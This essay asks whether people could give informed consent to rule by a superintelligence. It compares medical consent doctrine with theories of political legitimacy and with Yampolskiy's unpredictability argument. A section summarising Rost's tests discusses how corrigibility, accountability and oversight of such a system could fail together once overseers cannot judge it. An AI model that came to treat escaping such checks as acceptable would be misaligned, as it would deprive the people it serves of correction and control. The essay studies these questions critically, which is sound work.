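# Informed consent to rule by a superintelligence that people cannot fully understand

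## What informed consent requires and what authorizing a superintelligent ruler would mean

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely, after hearing the relevant facts and understanding them well enough. Doctors need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they experiment on people. Over the past century, courts, governments and philosophers have worked out in some detail what it requires, mostly for cases where one person asks another for permission to do one fairly specific thing. Rule by a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, would be a far larger and vaguer thing to permit, and it is not obvious that anyone could understand it well enough to give informed consent.

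A woman with a failing heart valve signs a consent form for an operation to replace it. She knows that the surgeon will open her chest, that she will probably live longer if he does, and that some patients die during surgery. She has no idea how the heart-lung machine will keep her alive during the operation, and she could name perhaps three of the eight complications the surgeon described. Most hospitals would accept her signature, and most people would think that was right.

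Suppose a country votes on whether to hand its government to a superintelligence. Voters are told, accurately, that the machine will set taxes, write laws and settle disputes, and that its decisions will bind everyone. They believe this and approve the proposal by a wide margin. But none of them could follow the reasoning behind the machine's future decisions, and nobody, including its makers, could list those decisions in advance. Like the patient, the voters half understand what they are agreeing to. Her surgeon could explain most of what she doesn't understand in an afternoon with a few diagrams, but it is unclear who could do the same for the voters.

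### What consent does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* presents consent as a transaction in which one party, A, consents to another party, B, doing something to A, under a certain description of what B will do. That description is important, though easy to overlook.

Mary Schloendorff came to the New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. The doctors found a lump and told her that they could not determine what it was without examining her under ether. She agreed to the examination. By her own account she told the house physician that there must be no operation, and she repeated it to the night nurse and to the doctor who gave her the gas. While she was unconscious the surgeons removed a tumour. Gangrene set in afterwards in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers. The doctors disputed her story, but the trial judge had directed a verdict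 against her without letting the jury decide, so in *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914) the Court of Appeals of New York had to take it as true. On that story she had agreed to the ether and to an examination, and the surgeons had done something that did not fall under that description. The court called it trespass, which is a different wrong from carelessness. (She lost all the same. She had sued the hospital, and the court held that the surgeons were not its servants.)

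A permission covers only what fits the description under which someone gave it. "Government by this system" is such a description, but it contains little detail. A voter who approves it has approved whatever the phrase covers, and if she has no idea what that might include, it is hard to say how much she has approved.

Consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise violate a right. For example, cutting into a stranger's chest is a grave assault, but the stranger's agreement can make it surgery. Many philosophers call this effect moral "magic", a word that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1996 article by Heidi Hurd. Consent is valid when it has this effect. A signature that someone obtains by fraud is not valid consent, because it does not change what that person may do.

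In medicine, at least, benefit does not replace permission. Doctors may not carry out a substantial intervention on a competent adult without her agreement, even if it would help her, every physician recommends it, and she said yes several times before changing her mind. This matters for superintelligence because some of the most striking arguments about it are based on benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky bypass operation. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it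 raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

If Bostrom's arithmetic is right, a patient would certainly want to hear it before deciding. But a surgeon who relied on it without asking her would still be operating without her consent, as the surgeons in *Schloendorff* did. Bostrom is also writing about whether and when to build superintelligence, and a people could accept his case for building one and still decline to take orders from it.

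### The elements, and where they came from

In 1982 the polling firm Louis Harris and Associates asked American physicians what the term "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26% mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and only 9% mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Most seem to have thought it meant explaining things to the patient. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and Ruth Faden, who report the survey in their encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* (1995), think these doctors had mistaken one part for the whole. Informed consent is usually divided into five parts: capacity, disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness and the consent itself. Lawyers and officials arrived at these piecemeal, often in response to a particular wrong.

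Capacity is the ability to understand a decision and make it. The most famous line of the Schloendorff opinion gives every human being "of adult years and sound mind" the right to decide what happens to his own body. The opinion doesn't cover what a patient must know, because the patient in the case had forbidden the operation, and that was enough to show she hadn't consented.

*The Nuremberg Code* of 1947 came out of the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. It makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential", rules out force, fraud, deceit and duress, and requires that the subject have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension of the elements of the subject matter involved". Before accepting consent, the experimenter must explain the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and methods, the inconveniences and hazards reasonably expected, and the possible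 effects on the subject's health or person. The Code does not specify how much comprehension is "sufficient".

In ordinary medicine the duty to inform came later. Martin Salgo's legs were paralysed after doctors injected dye into his aorta to X-ray it, and the doctors admitted that they had not explained the details of the procedure or its possible dangers. In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957), a California appeal court held that physicians fail in their duty if they withhold facts "necessary to form the basis of an intelligent consent". The court also left physicians some discretion, because hearing every remote risk might frighten a nervous patient out of a necessary operation. According to *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy*, this opinion introduced the term "informed consent" to medical law.

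The World Medical Association's 1964 Declaration of Helsinki gave more specific guidelines than the Nuremberg Code and also made informed consent necessary for ethical research. Abuses continued despite both documents. In her encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent*, the bioethicist Janet Malek describes a 1966 article in which the physician Henry Beecher identified 22 ethically troubling studies. She also describes the Tuskegee study, which from 1932 to 1972 followed untreated syphilis in poor Black men who had never agreed to take part. Partly in response, a US national commission produced the Belmont Report (1979), which divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

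Salgo's doctors would have met their duty by telling him the facts. The Belmont Report also requires comprehension: "Investigators are responsible for ascertaining that the subject has comprehended the information." It suggests oral or written tests where suitable, and holds that the obligation grows as the risks become more serious. If a similar duty applied to handing over a government, someone would have to find out whether the voters had understood, and it is hard to think of a case where that duty would be stronger.

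Beauchamp and Faden divide the consent itself into deciding and authorizing. In their account, going along with an act is not enough to authorize it. A person must authorize it intentionally, "with substantial understanding and in substantial absence of control by others", and know that she is doing so. One quite likely route to machine government would fail this test. Officials might take an AI's advice because it is good, then take it because it has always been good, and finally stop checking it. After twenty years, the system would govern without anyone ever having authorized it.

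Beauchamp and Faden also distinguish this kind of consent from approval that merely satisfies an institution's rules. A person can give one without the other. A thoughtful sixteen-year-old may fully authorize her treatment even though the law treats her agreement as void, while an adult who signs a consent form without reading it does little more than complete the hospital's paperwork. A referendum with an honest count and high turnout would give a superintelligence institutional approval, but whether the voters had also authorized it in the fuller sense would depend on what they had understood.

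Understanding matters much more for consent than for refusal. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and useful operation because he is mistaken about a simple fact, and there is no time to correct him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that doctors still may not force the operation on him, even though his choice was uninformed. By the same logic, voters can validly reject a superintelligent ruler without knowing anything about it.

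Philosophers disagree about how much consent requires, and some doubt that it requires comprehension at all. The extremes are easier to reject. Beauchamp and Faden observe that if the test were "full disclosure and complete understanding", nobody would ever give informed consent, and that if a signature were enough, the term would lose its moral significance. The case of the woman with the heart valve falls somewhere between these extremes.

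### Which machines would rule

A superintelligence, as defined above, would outdo the best humans at planning, science, persuasion, and judging arguments about how it ought to behave. Bostrom reasonably declines to define the term precisely in his paper on timing, since his argument doesn't depend on a precise definition. For consent, however, it matters a great deal how far the ruler's abilities exceed those of humans. A ruler slightly cleverer than the best civil servants would pose only the mild problem of consent that every government already poses.

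A superintelligent system is not necessarily a ruler. In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom sorted such systems by what they do. An oracle, in the words of the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, is "an AI that does nothing but answer questions". A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" (Bostrom, quoted in the chapter summary *Superintelligence*, 2020) and pursues broad and possibly very long-range objectives.

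Only a sovereign would need people's authorization to rule, because it would make the final binding decisions itself. People who consult an oracle hear its answer and then decide for themselves, as a patient does with a second opinion. A genie has great power, but its commander chooses how to use that power, so the question of who may rule is about the commander. These distinctions will blur in practice. A parliament that enacted whatever its oracle recommended would in effect be ruled by the oracle, and a genie whose standing command was "govern us" would have become a sovereign.

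Under superintelligent rule, a superintelligence makes binding decisions for people rather than merely advising them. Authorization is the act by which those people give it the right to do so. The term "sovereign" in the sense above is a little too wide, because it would also cover a superintelligence that terraformed an empty planet and ruled nobody.

### The question

Which facts about superintelligent rule would people have to be told and understand before they could validly authorize it? Can human beings understand those facts?

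The disclosure requirement covers what the party asking for consent must tell the other, and the comprehension requirement covers what the person consenting must understand. Both cover only material information, meaning facts that could change that person's decision. The woman with the heart valve could leave the engineering of the pump to others because knowing it would not have changed her decision.

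The Nuremberg list is a usable starting point for deciding what might be material. Its items on duration and purpose carry over easily to government, since anyone can understand that the arrangement will last ten years or forever, and the purpose would fit in a sentence. The "method and means" are harder to explain if the method is a course of reasoning that no human could follow, and so are the hazards "reasonably to be expected" from decisions that nobody can yet name. A clinical standard may also not belong in politics at all. The Belmont commissioners declined to make any policy on social experimentation and left the problem to a successor body.

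Consent can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding. A vote cast under threat does not give valid consent, however well informed the voters are, and neither does a vote won by lying. To isolate the effect of incomprehension, we assume from here on that the people asked are competent adults who choose freely, and that the ruler means well. Any remaining defect in their consent must then lie in what they knew or understood.

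"Competent" here means only that people have the ordinary faculties of a healthy adult. Malek notes that capacity varies with the decision, so a patient may be fit to accept a drip but unfit to agree to major surgery. Someone could argue on that basis that no human being has the capacity to consent to superintelligent rule, but that argument would restate the comprehension problem. The assumption of good will is only that the ruler means well. It doesn't assume that voters can tell, and this is still among the things they might need to understand.

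Consent still matters when whoever is in charge means well. The court described the surgeon in charge of Mary Schloendorff's case as one of the most eminent in New York, and nothing in its opinion suggests that he had bad intentions toward her.

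## Whether a medical standard applies to political rule

Plato thought governed people were in much the same position as sick people. In the *Republic* he argues that a man who is ill must go to the physician, and "he who wants to be governed, to him who is able to govern". He meant this as an attack on democracy, since people don't choose medical treatments by vote. He was also impatient with explanations. A character in his *Laws* laughs at doctors who teach the sick about their illness, because a sick man "does not want to be made a doctor, but to get well". If Plato was right on both points, a superintelligence that governs better than any human ought to govern, and nobody would need to understand how it does so.

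Most people now reject Plato's views on both politics and medicine. Nir Eyal, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent, points out that the usual defence of democracy, the Condorcet jury theorem, doesn't help with the medical case. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question. If each has a 55% chance of being right and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. (If each has a 45% chance, the majority will almost always be wrong.) The theorem is a weak defence against rule by a superintelligence, because at best it shows that many ordinary judges can beat a few good ones. A machine that was right more often than the majority would be the better judge by the same standard.

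A single patient can overrule every cardiologist in the hospital, even if the cardiologists are right. Medicine's reason for rejecting Plato's rule by experts therefore can't be that the patient knows better. This makes it a stronger reason than Condorcet's, which relies on the combined judgment of many people, when the would-be ruler is cleverer than everyone else put together.

Whether the patient's veto should extend to political subjects depends on why patients have it. Eyal examines seven possible reasons, some of which concern the body. He quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who says he can move out of a house his architect has spoiled but cannot move out of his body. A government is harder to leave than a house but easier to leave than a body, and a superintelligence that governed the whole world would be closer to the body. Other reasons on Eyal's list, such as the value of running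 one's own life and of not living under someone else's arbitrary control, apply to political subjects as well as to patients. Eyal leaves open whether medicine and politics share a principle. If they do, he notes, at least one field's view of consent must change, because followers of John Locke often say that people tacitly consent to their government, and tacit consent would not be enough for most medical studies.

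### Elections bind people who know very little

The most obvious objection to a medical standard is that no government has ever met it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) recounts that the philosopher Jason Brennan considers voters so incompetent that he would restrict who takes part in politics. One can reject his restrictions and still accept much of his view of voters. Plenty of people vote for a party whose tax plans they have misunderstood, and it still governs them if it wins. A surgeon would be at fault for relying on consent that rested on so large a misunderstanding.

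The medical standard also fits public health poorly. Officials change traffic rules in ways that greatly affect accident rates, and nobody thinks they need each driver's consent. In Eyal's example, many people accept a ban on smoking in bars that adds to the stigma of smoking, even if lawmakers intend the stigma partly to push smokers to quit. Most of them would condemn a doctor who mocked a patient's smell for the same purpose. Patients can also withdraw consent at any point before an operation, whereas voters cannot take back a vote they have cast.

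The woman with the failing heart valve accepted a risk to her own body, but a voter who authorizes a ruler does so on behalf of everyone, including those who voted against it. The philosopher Seth Lazar raises a similar worry about the terms and conditions of digital platforms in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022). When one user shares her data, he observes, companies can draw inferences about people who never agreed to share theirs, and she has no authority to expose them to that. He also doubts that consent justifies much when people have no reasonable alternative to giving it. That doubt is about freedom, and would remain even if everyone understood the terms perfectly.

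I think the point about other people is correct, and it rules out the most literal version of the medical standard. If everyone had a patient's veto, one objector could prevent any government from forming. But understanding may still matter. Lazar thinks that authorizing a government is structurally similar to consenting, but "more attenuated, institutionalised, and inherently collective". He argues that both acts are doubtful when the people performing them are uninformed. He imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables and lets a computer choose them at random, in secret and without keeping a record. The next day, strangers order people to pick up litter, and none can show they have the right to. Lazar concludes that the town tried to grant authority and failed.

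The argument from elections is weaker than it looks, because an election gives limited powers for a few years to people whom journalists, judges and political rivals can follow and criticize. Voters who choose badly can find out and choose again, so they need to know very little at the start. The same checks apply to the officials who write traffic rules. Eyal points out that citizens may delegate many decisions to representatives but may not waive their voting rights altogether. Approving open-ended rule by a superintelligence would be much closer to giving up the vote than to choosing a prime minister.

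I find another of Eyal's cases harder to answer. When researchers study anonymized health records, the main danger is that someone will steal or leak the data. Few patients could judge that danger, so asking them for informed consent may protect nobody. Better security would help more. Someone could likewise argue that if no voter can evaluate a superintelligence, asking voters is an empty formality, and the effort should go into making the machine safe.

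An expert can inspect a hospital's data security and explain any hole to the hospital's directors, but it is not clear that anyone could do the same for a superintelligent ruler. Eyal also wants democratic decisions about the risk that remains after security measures. That remainder might be small for health records, but under a superintelligent government it could be most of the risk, and voters would again be asked to consent to something they cannot fully understand.

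### When consent has to be robust

A nurse with a long queue takes blood from a man who has no idea what the risks of a needle are. Eyal thinks she does not owe him a lecture, because the risks are tiny. On his account, informed consent has no single threshold. Robust consent, which is formal, hard to waive and demanding about information, becomes more necessary as an intervention becomes riskier, has a larger impact on someone's life and involves more controversial values. It also becomes more necessary when the practitioner has conflicts of interest or works without supervision. (He includes how private the affected part of the body is, which has no obvious political counterpart.)

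Superintelligent rule would be at or near the top of each of these scales. Even a well-meaning ruler could make a mistake, and the mistake would affect everyone at once. Its decisions would shape nearly every part of people's lives, perhaps permanently. Governing also means taking sides on punishment, inheritance, religion and the end of life, where people who agree on all the facts still disagree. The ruler's overseers would be less capable than the ruler at almost everything they were supposed to check. Assuming that the ruler means well removes the conflict of interest but does not make its work easier to check.

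Eyal built his scale from medical cases, and his public health examples suggest that a decision can have a large impact without requiring individual consent. I would give more weight to supervision. People tolerate consequential decisions without individual consent mostly when someone competent is supervising the decision-maker, and nobody competent would be supervising a superintelligence.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024), a paper about software that makes decisions about people, reaches almost the reverse of Eyal's conclusion. Stone and Mittelstadt think that consent might legitimize low-risk systems but is inappropriate where the stakes are high, partly because people can rarely refuse a high-stakes system, such as one that a criminal court uses. They also expect that some of the public will never understand such systems well enough for meaningful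 consent, however good the explanations become.

The two views are compatible. Eyal describes when people most need to give informed consent, while Stone and Mittelstadt describe when they are able to. Rule by a superintelligence would create the greatest need for informed consent where people are least able to give it. One natural response is to look for another basis for the ruler's authority.

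### Whether other theories of authority avoid the problem

The simplest alternative is competence: the machine might have authority just because it governs better than anyone else. The philosopher David Estlund calls this the expert/boss fallacy, because knowing better than other people does not make you their boss. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a careful investor with an impulsive friend. If you were the investor, you would manage your friend's finances better than she does, but you would not be entitled to manage them, and she could still object however good your returns were.

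Some philosophers hold that good results are enough, at least for governments. Rost calls this the strongest case for government by AI but argues that it leads to a regress. To know that the results are good, people need measures of how well things are going and a way to tell whether those measures capture what they care about. Perhaps only the superintelligence could tell. Rost's regress argument applies most to subtle, long-range effects, since people can recognize a disaster such as a famine on their own.

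Joseph Raz's "service conception" is a more careful version of the same thought. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if following its orders helps people do what they already had reason to do. A patient who follows a good doctor's orders gets healthier, as she wanted, even if she doesn't understand the doctor's reasoning. This account might support rule by a superintelligence, but Raz restricts it to cases where people can judge the authority's performance for themselves. To do that, they would have to rely on a track record that the superintelligence may be able to shape.

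John Rawls set a different condition for legitimacy, which is that political power must conform to a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. He wanted it to be justified by "public reason", meaning reasons that are accessible to every citizen. Rost argues that a superintelligence would fail this test because citizens cannot accept or reject reasons that they cannot assess. This argument may go too far, because Rawls, as Stone and Mittelstadt stress, required public reasons only for fundamental matters and thought that many, perhaps most, political questions lay outside them. Citizens might therefore approve a short charter for reasons that they all understand, and then let the superintelligence decide matters such as fuel duty. I think this narrows the problem but does not remove it, because anyone who asks why the charter should give one system so much power will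 need to know something about how that system will decide.

Philip Pettit's theory is the hardest to reconcile with such rule. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the *capacity* to interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. On this view, a slave with a gentle master is unfree even if the master never gives an order. By the same reasoning, a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate its subjects unless they could effectively contest its decisions, which would require them to recognize when something was wrong. Lazar does not share Pettit's ideal, because he thinks eliminating every possibility of domination is neither feasible nor desirable. He would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference. He still thinks people have good reason to overthrow a wise and benign dictator simply because he is a dictator.

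Evan Fox-Decent's theory of the state does not require consent. He compares the state to a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in another's interest, as a trustee does for a child, and a child does not choose her trustee. But the people must still be able to end the arrangement, so they need some way to tell when the ruler is failing them. Rost regards this theory as both the most favorable to a superintelligent ruler and the one most undermined by the gap in ability between ruler and people.

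Of all these thinkers, Estlund leaves the least room to justify rule by a superintelligence, because his argument holds however much the machine knows. He explains why competence does not confer authority, but he does not identify what does. The obvious candidate is still some act by the people concerned.

### Rost's six tests

Rost thinks these theories all fail because they assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and the ruled. Nobody stated the assumption because it had always been true. Rost makes it explicit by testing an imaginary arrangement much more modest than full superintelligent rule. A superintelligence has authority over one limited domain, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Lower governments keep every other power. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system, and they must reauthorize it periodically. Rost also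 assumes that the machine is at least trying to do its job.

The six tests come from political theory and AI safety research. Rost applies each one first to a human institution or a tool, and then to the superintelligence.

| Test | Existing case | Problem with a superintelligence | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Software that predicts reoffending, which Wisconsin judges may consult in sentencing | Citizens cannot assess reasons they cannot follow | Structural; needs new theory |
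| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot evaluate its explanations or trace its effects | Depends on current technology |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | It must accept limits that it could overcome | Depends on current technology, though this is contested |
| Non-domination | The European Commission | It has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere | Structural; needs new theory |
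| Subsidiarity: decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them | National parliaments' power to challenge EU proposals | Its better performance keeps drawing powers upward | Structural; better design might help |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Structural; better design might help |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist however engineers and lawyers built the arrangement, and he identifies four. Courts that enforce the limits of the mandate might keep decisions at the right level, and several superintelligences that check one another might remove the dependence on a single system. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder to secure. Rost thinks political philosophers would have to work out what it means to justify a decision to people who cannot follow the justification, or to contest a ruler that outperforms its challengers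 at everything.

Rost's most original claim is that the checks would fail together. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still be under control, because its governor must testify before legislators with economists on their staff, and politicians can appoint someone else when the term ends. If one check is weak, the others make up for it. But they all work only because the overseers can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Without that ability, the overseers could not assess the bank's reasons, question its testimony or tell when to replace its head. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on this ability, so a people that lost it would lose all three.

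The Roman dictatorship depended heavily on other people's ability to judge and resist the dictator. He had full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the emergency in sixteen days and resigned. He was an ordinary man, and other Romans could see that the crisis was over and could have made life difficult for him if he had stayed.

An obvious objection is that Rost's tests are biased, because democratic theorists designed them for rulers whom people can understand, and a ruler whom people cannot understand is bound to fail them. Rost replies that biased tests would not give varied results for human institutions, as these do. I am only partly convinced. The reply shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't explain why a superintelligence should have to pass them, especially to someone who thinks good outcomes are enough.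 Rost also treats failure on any one test as fatal, while admitting that existing institutions don't pass all six perfectly. And Rost accepts that if a superintelligence's reasoning were merely hidden, and people could follow it once they saw it, the failure of legitimacy would become an engineering problem.

These complaints do not refute the argument about shared dependence. It applies even more strongly to the ruler that voters were asked to approve in the opening example, because that ruler's domain was unlimited and its rule had no renewal date.

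### What a government has to explain

Lazar offers the most hopeful account of what people would need to understand. He holds that anyone who governs must pursue justified ends, follow proper procedures and have the right to be in charge. He argues that in a democracy the people must be able to tell whether their rulers meet the last two requirements. A state that used power in a way that left its citizens unable to find this out would fail both, however good its laws. Rulers therefore owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the individuals a decision affects.

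These explanations need not be technical. Lazar wants any reasonably competent citizen to be able to determine who authorized a decision, what rule it applied, what evidence it used and whether it treated like cases alike. One of his examples is Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. A lawsuit later revealed that the system relied on averaging people's incomes, a method it should not have used, and Australians could understand that error without reading the code.

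Lazar considers a medical objection that sounds rather like Plato. Most people would choose a mysterious treatment over one that doctors can explain if the mysterious one worked better. He agrees, but thinks medicine is special. Researchers can test a drug in randomized trials, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Government usually lacks these advantages. For example, nobody can run a randomized trial on whether a particular defendant would have offended again if the judge had released him.

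If the ruler means well, it and its subjects want roughly the same thing, so part of Plato's analogy holds again. But there would still be no equivalent of clinical trials, because there is only one world to govern and people could not easily compare it with the same world under human rule.

The difficulty for a superintelligence is Lazar's further requirement that people have some access to their rulers' reasons. He imagines a man who makes every decision by horoscope and, by sheer luck, does very well. Lazar thinks this man is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right, and that the same is true of a community. A superintelligence might satisfy every demand about rules, evidence and authorization while people still could not understand its deeper reasons. Its subjects would then be in the same position as the man with the horoscope,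 except that their good results would not come from luck. Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so he could say that such a government was partly legitimate, but he was writing about much weaker systems and does not settle how legitimate it would be.

### Public support is a different thing from informed consent

People have begun to demand a say in whether anyone should build a superintelligence and, less often, in whether it should rule. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on development until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. According to Rost, more than 133,000 people have signed it. Rost also cites researchers, including Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the institute, for the stronger view that developing superintelligence without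 humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026), published on 4 September 2026, argues that AI companies are deploying dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people".

On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that AI executives disagreed about whether humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed the idea to people inside the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he held this view. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as writing that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied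 in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology at all. He asked whether any public would choose, through a citizens' assembly or a "Brexit-scale referendum", to let AI improve itself.

A Blue Rose Research poll gives some idea of the answer. It asked slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reported on 28 November that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 67% took a negative view of an AI-run future and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Only 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all, so at least 14% of the sample rejected rule by a superintelligence but did not want to rule out its existence.

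Teslo reads these figures as a rejection of AI "gone right", which seems fair, since the pollsters left out the catastrophes. But some people in polls like this are unsure, so the other 41% can't all be counted as willing subjects. When Blue Rose asked about a world without work, 65% rejected it, 20% welcomed it and 15% did not know.

If the numbers were reversed and 59% of Americans liked the idea, that would be public support, a measure of how many people favour something. Informed consent is an act that the poll's respondents did not perform, and nobody had to check what they understood. A "yes" in a poll therefore authorizes nothing, whereas a "no" in a real vote would count however little the voters knew, as a patient's refusal does.

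Stone and Mittelstadt make a related distinction between power that people *believe* is legitimate and power that is. The public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect more such mistakes about automated systems, because these systems seem objective and people stop questioning whatever they use every day. A superintelligence that had run the trains and hospitals smoothly for ten years might well be popular, but its popularity would not show that anyone understood what they were accepting.

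Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean public recognition, and warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a political crisis if people did not accept its right to decide. The term "buy-in" in the Statement on Superintelligence could mean either this recognition or consent, so a government could try to satisfy the statement with a good advertising campaign. Consent doesn't require enthusiasm, since a patient can dread chemotherapy, understand it well and still agree to it.

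## What people could not comprehend about such rule

A short argument leads from the voters' ignorance to the conclusion that no vote could validly put a superintelligence in charge:

1. People can validly authorize something only if they comprehend what they are authorizing.
2. Nobody can comprehend what a superintelligence will do.
3. Therefore nobody can validly authorize a superintelligence to rule.

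The argument works only if "comprehend" means the same thing in both premises. Philosophers dispute the first premise because they disagree about how much a person must understand to give valid consent. The second premise combines several kinds of ignorance, some much worse for consent than others. It can look true by definition, since a machine that people fully comprehended would hardly count as a superintelligence.

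The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has come close to arguing that people cannot give informed consent to an AI they cannot understand. Discussing chatbots in the 2023 magazine article *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, he accuses AI companies of "running an experiment on 8 billion people" and doubts that any of those people consented. He also says that nobody can give "a meaningful explanation for something with a trillion parameters", which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. He argues that a complete explanation would be the model itself, which nobody could comprehend. If he is right, the companies could not have obtained informed consent even by asking all eight billion people, and neither could anyone who asked a country to accept a superintelligent ruler. Yampolskiy's solution, which he repeated on the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, is a permanent ban on building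 general superintelligence.

### Five kinds of ignorance

On the same podcast, Yampolskiy says that people cannot predict how such a system will act in the world and, as a separate problem, that they cannot make sense of the numbers inside it. When people are deciding whether to authorize a ruler, it helps to distinguish five problems.

Reasoning is opaque when people cannot see it but could follow it if they did. Rost's example is COMPAS, the sentencing software from Wisconsin, which is a simple statistical model. The developer claimed its workings as a trade secret, and the court that examined its use could not force the company to reveal them. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who knew very little about each defendant, so people could probably have understood its method. A change in the law might have been enough to end this kind of ignorance.

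The opacity of modern AI systems is harder to remove, because their makers can print out every number in a model and still not know what most of them do. Researchers are building tools to find out. Yampolskiy is unimpressed, because discovering that one cell in a network responds to faces does little to explain the network as a whole. Rost likewise notes that current tools pick out individual features and do not explain decisions. Both criticisms are fair, but the science is unfinished, and opacity is still the kind of ignorance that better tools could reduce most.

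A superintelligence's rule would be incomprehensible if people could see everything about it and still not understand it. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Yampolskiy compares people to squirrels, which have no concept of guns or traps because such things are "outside of their world model". Wild raccoons are a better comparison if the ruler means well. Governments protect them from rabies by dropping bait containing vaccine from aircraft. A raccoon that eats the bait benefits, but no explanation would teach it what a virus is.

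Rost thinks we should expect a superintelligence to be incomprehensible. If it governs better because it can think in ways people can't, it would lose that advantage by limiting itself to arguments people can follow. But a machine could also govern better by taking ordinary steps very quickly and remembering all of them. Its reasoning could then be too long for a person to follow, just as reading a trillion numbers aloud at one per second would take about 32,000 years, even though each number is easy to read. Tools can help with reasoning that is merely long, by checking it mechanically or finding a shorter version. They would help much less if the individual steps were beyond human thought. Nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's reasoning would consist of such steps.

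People may also understand a decision afterwards that they could not have predicted. If the ruler closes a port in March, everyone may understand why by April, although no voter could have guessed in January that it would happen. Yampolskiy's best-known argument is about this difficulty of predicting particular choices. Better forecasting could reduce it. Running a copy of the ruler on imaginary cases could also help, but only for situations that somebody thought to test. On the podcast, Yampolskiy contrasts a program that books flights with one that does original physics. You can check that the first never books a departure later than the day you have to arrive, but it is much harder to decide what to check for inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

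Even the ruler would not know some of its future choices. If a new disease appears in twenty years, the ruler's response will depend on facts that do not exist today. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites the claim, associated with the physicist Stephen Wolfram, that the only way to learn what some complex programs will do is to run them. A ruler that planned to improve itself would also have to approve the design of its more intelligent successor without knowing exactly what that successor would do. Yampolskiy calls this Vinge's Principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The voters who approved the ruler would have been in a similar position. Better tools can't reveal a decision that the ruler has not yet made, although they may show how the ruler would make it.

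Finally, people may not know the ruler's goals or character. Even two well-meaning rulers could disagree about whether to let people smoke, climb dangerous mountains or refuse treatment, so assuming that the ruler means well is not enough to predict how it would rule. Yampolskiy observes that a system's makers may know its overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". That goal is so vague that almost any politician could accept it. Tests, interpretability tools and years of observed behaviour could reduce the uncertainty, but only if someone could judge the evidence.

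### Yampolskiy's proof

In a 2019 paper, Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take, even if they know its final goals. He offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, she could make the same decisions herself by copying its predicted choices. She would then be as intelligent as the machine. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can accurately predict all its decisions.

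The proof is sound enough if the predictor has to rely on her own mind. Someone who isn't clever could predict the machine's decisions by running an exact copy of it, but she would be relying on the machine's intelligence, so this exception weakens the proof only slightly.

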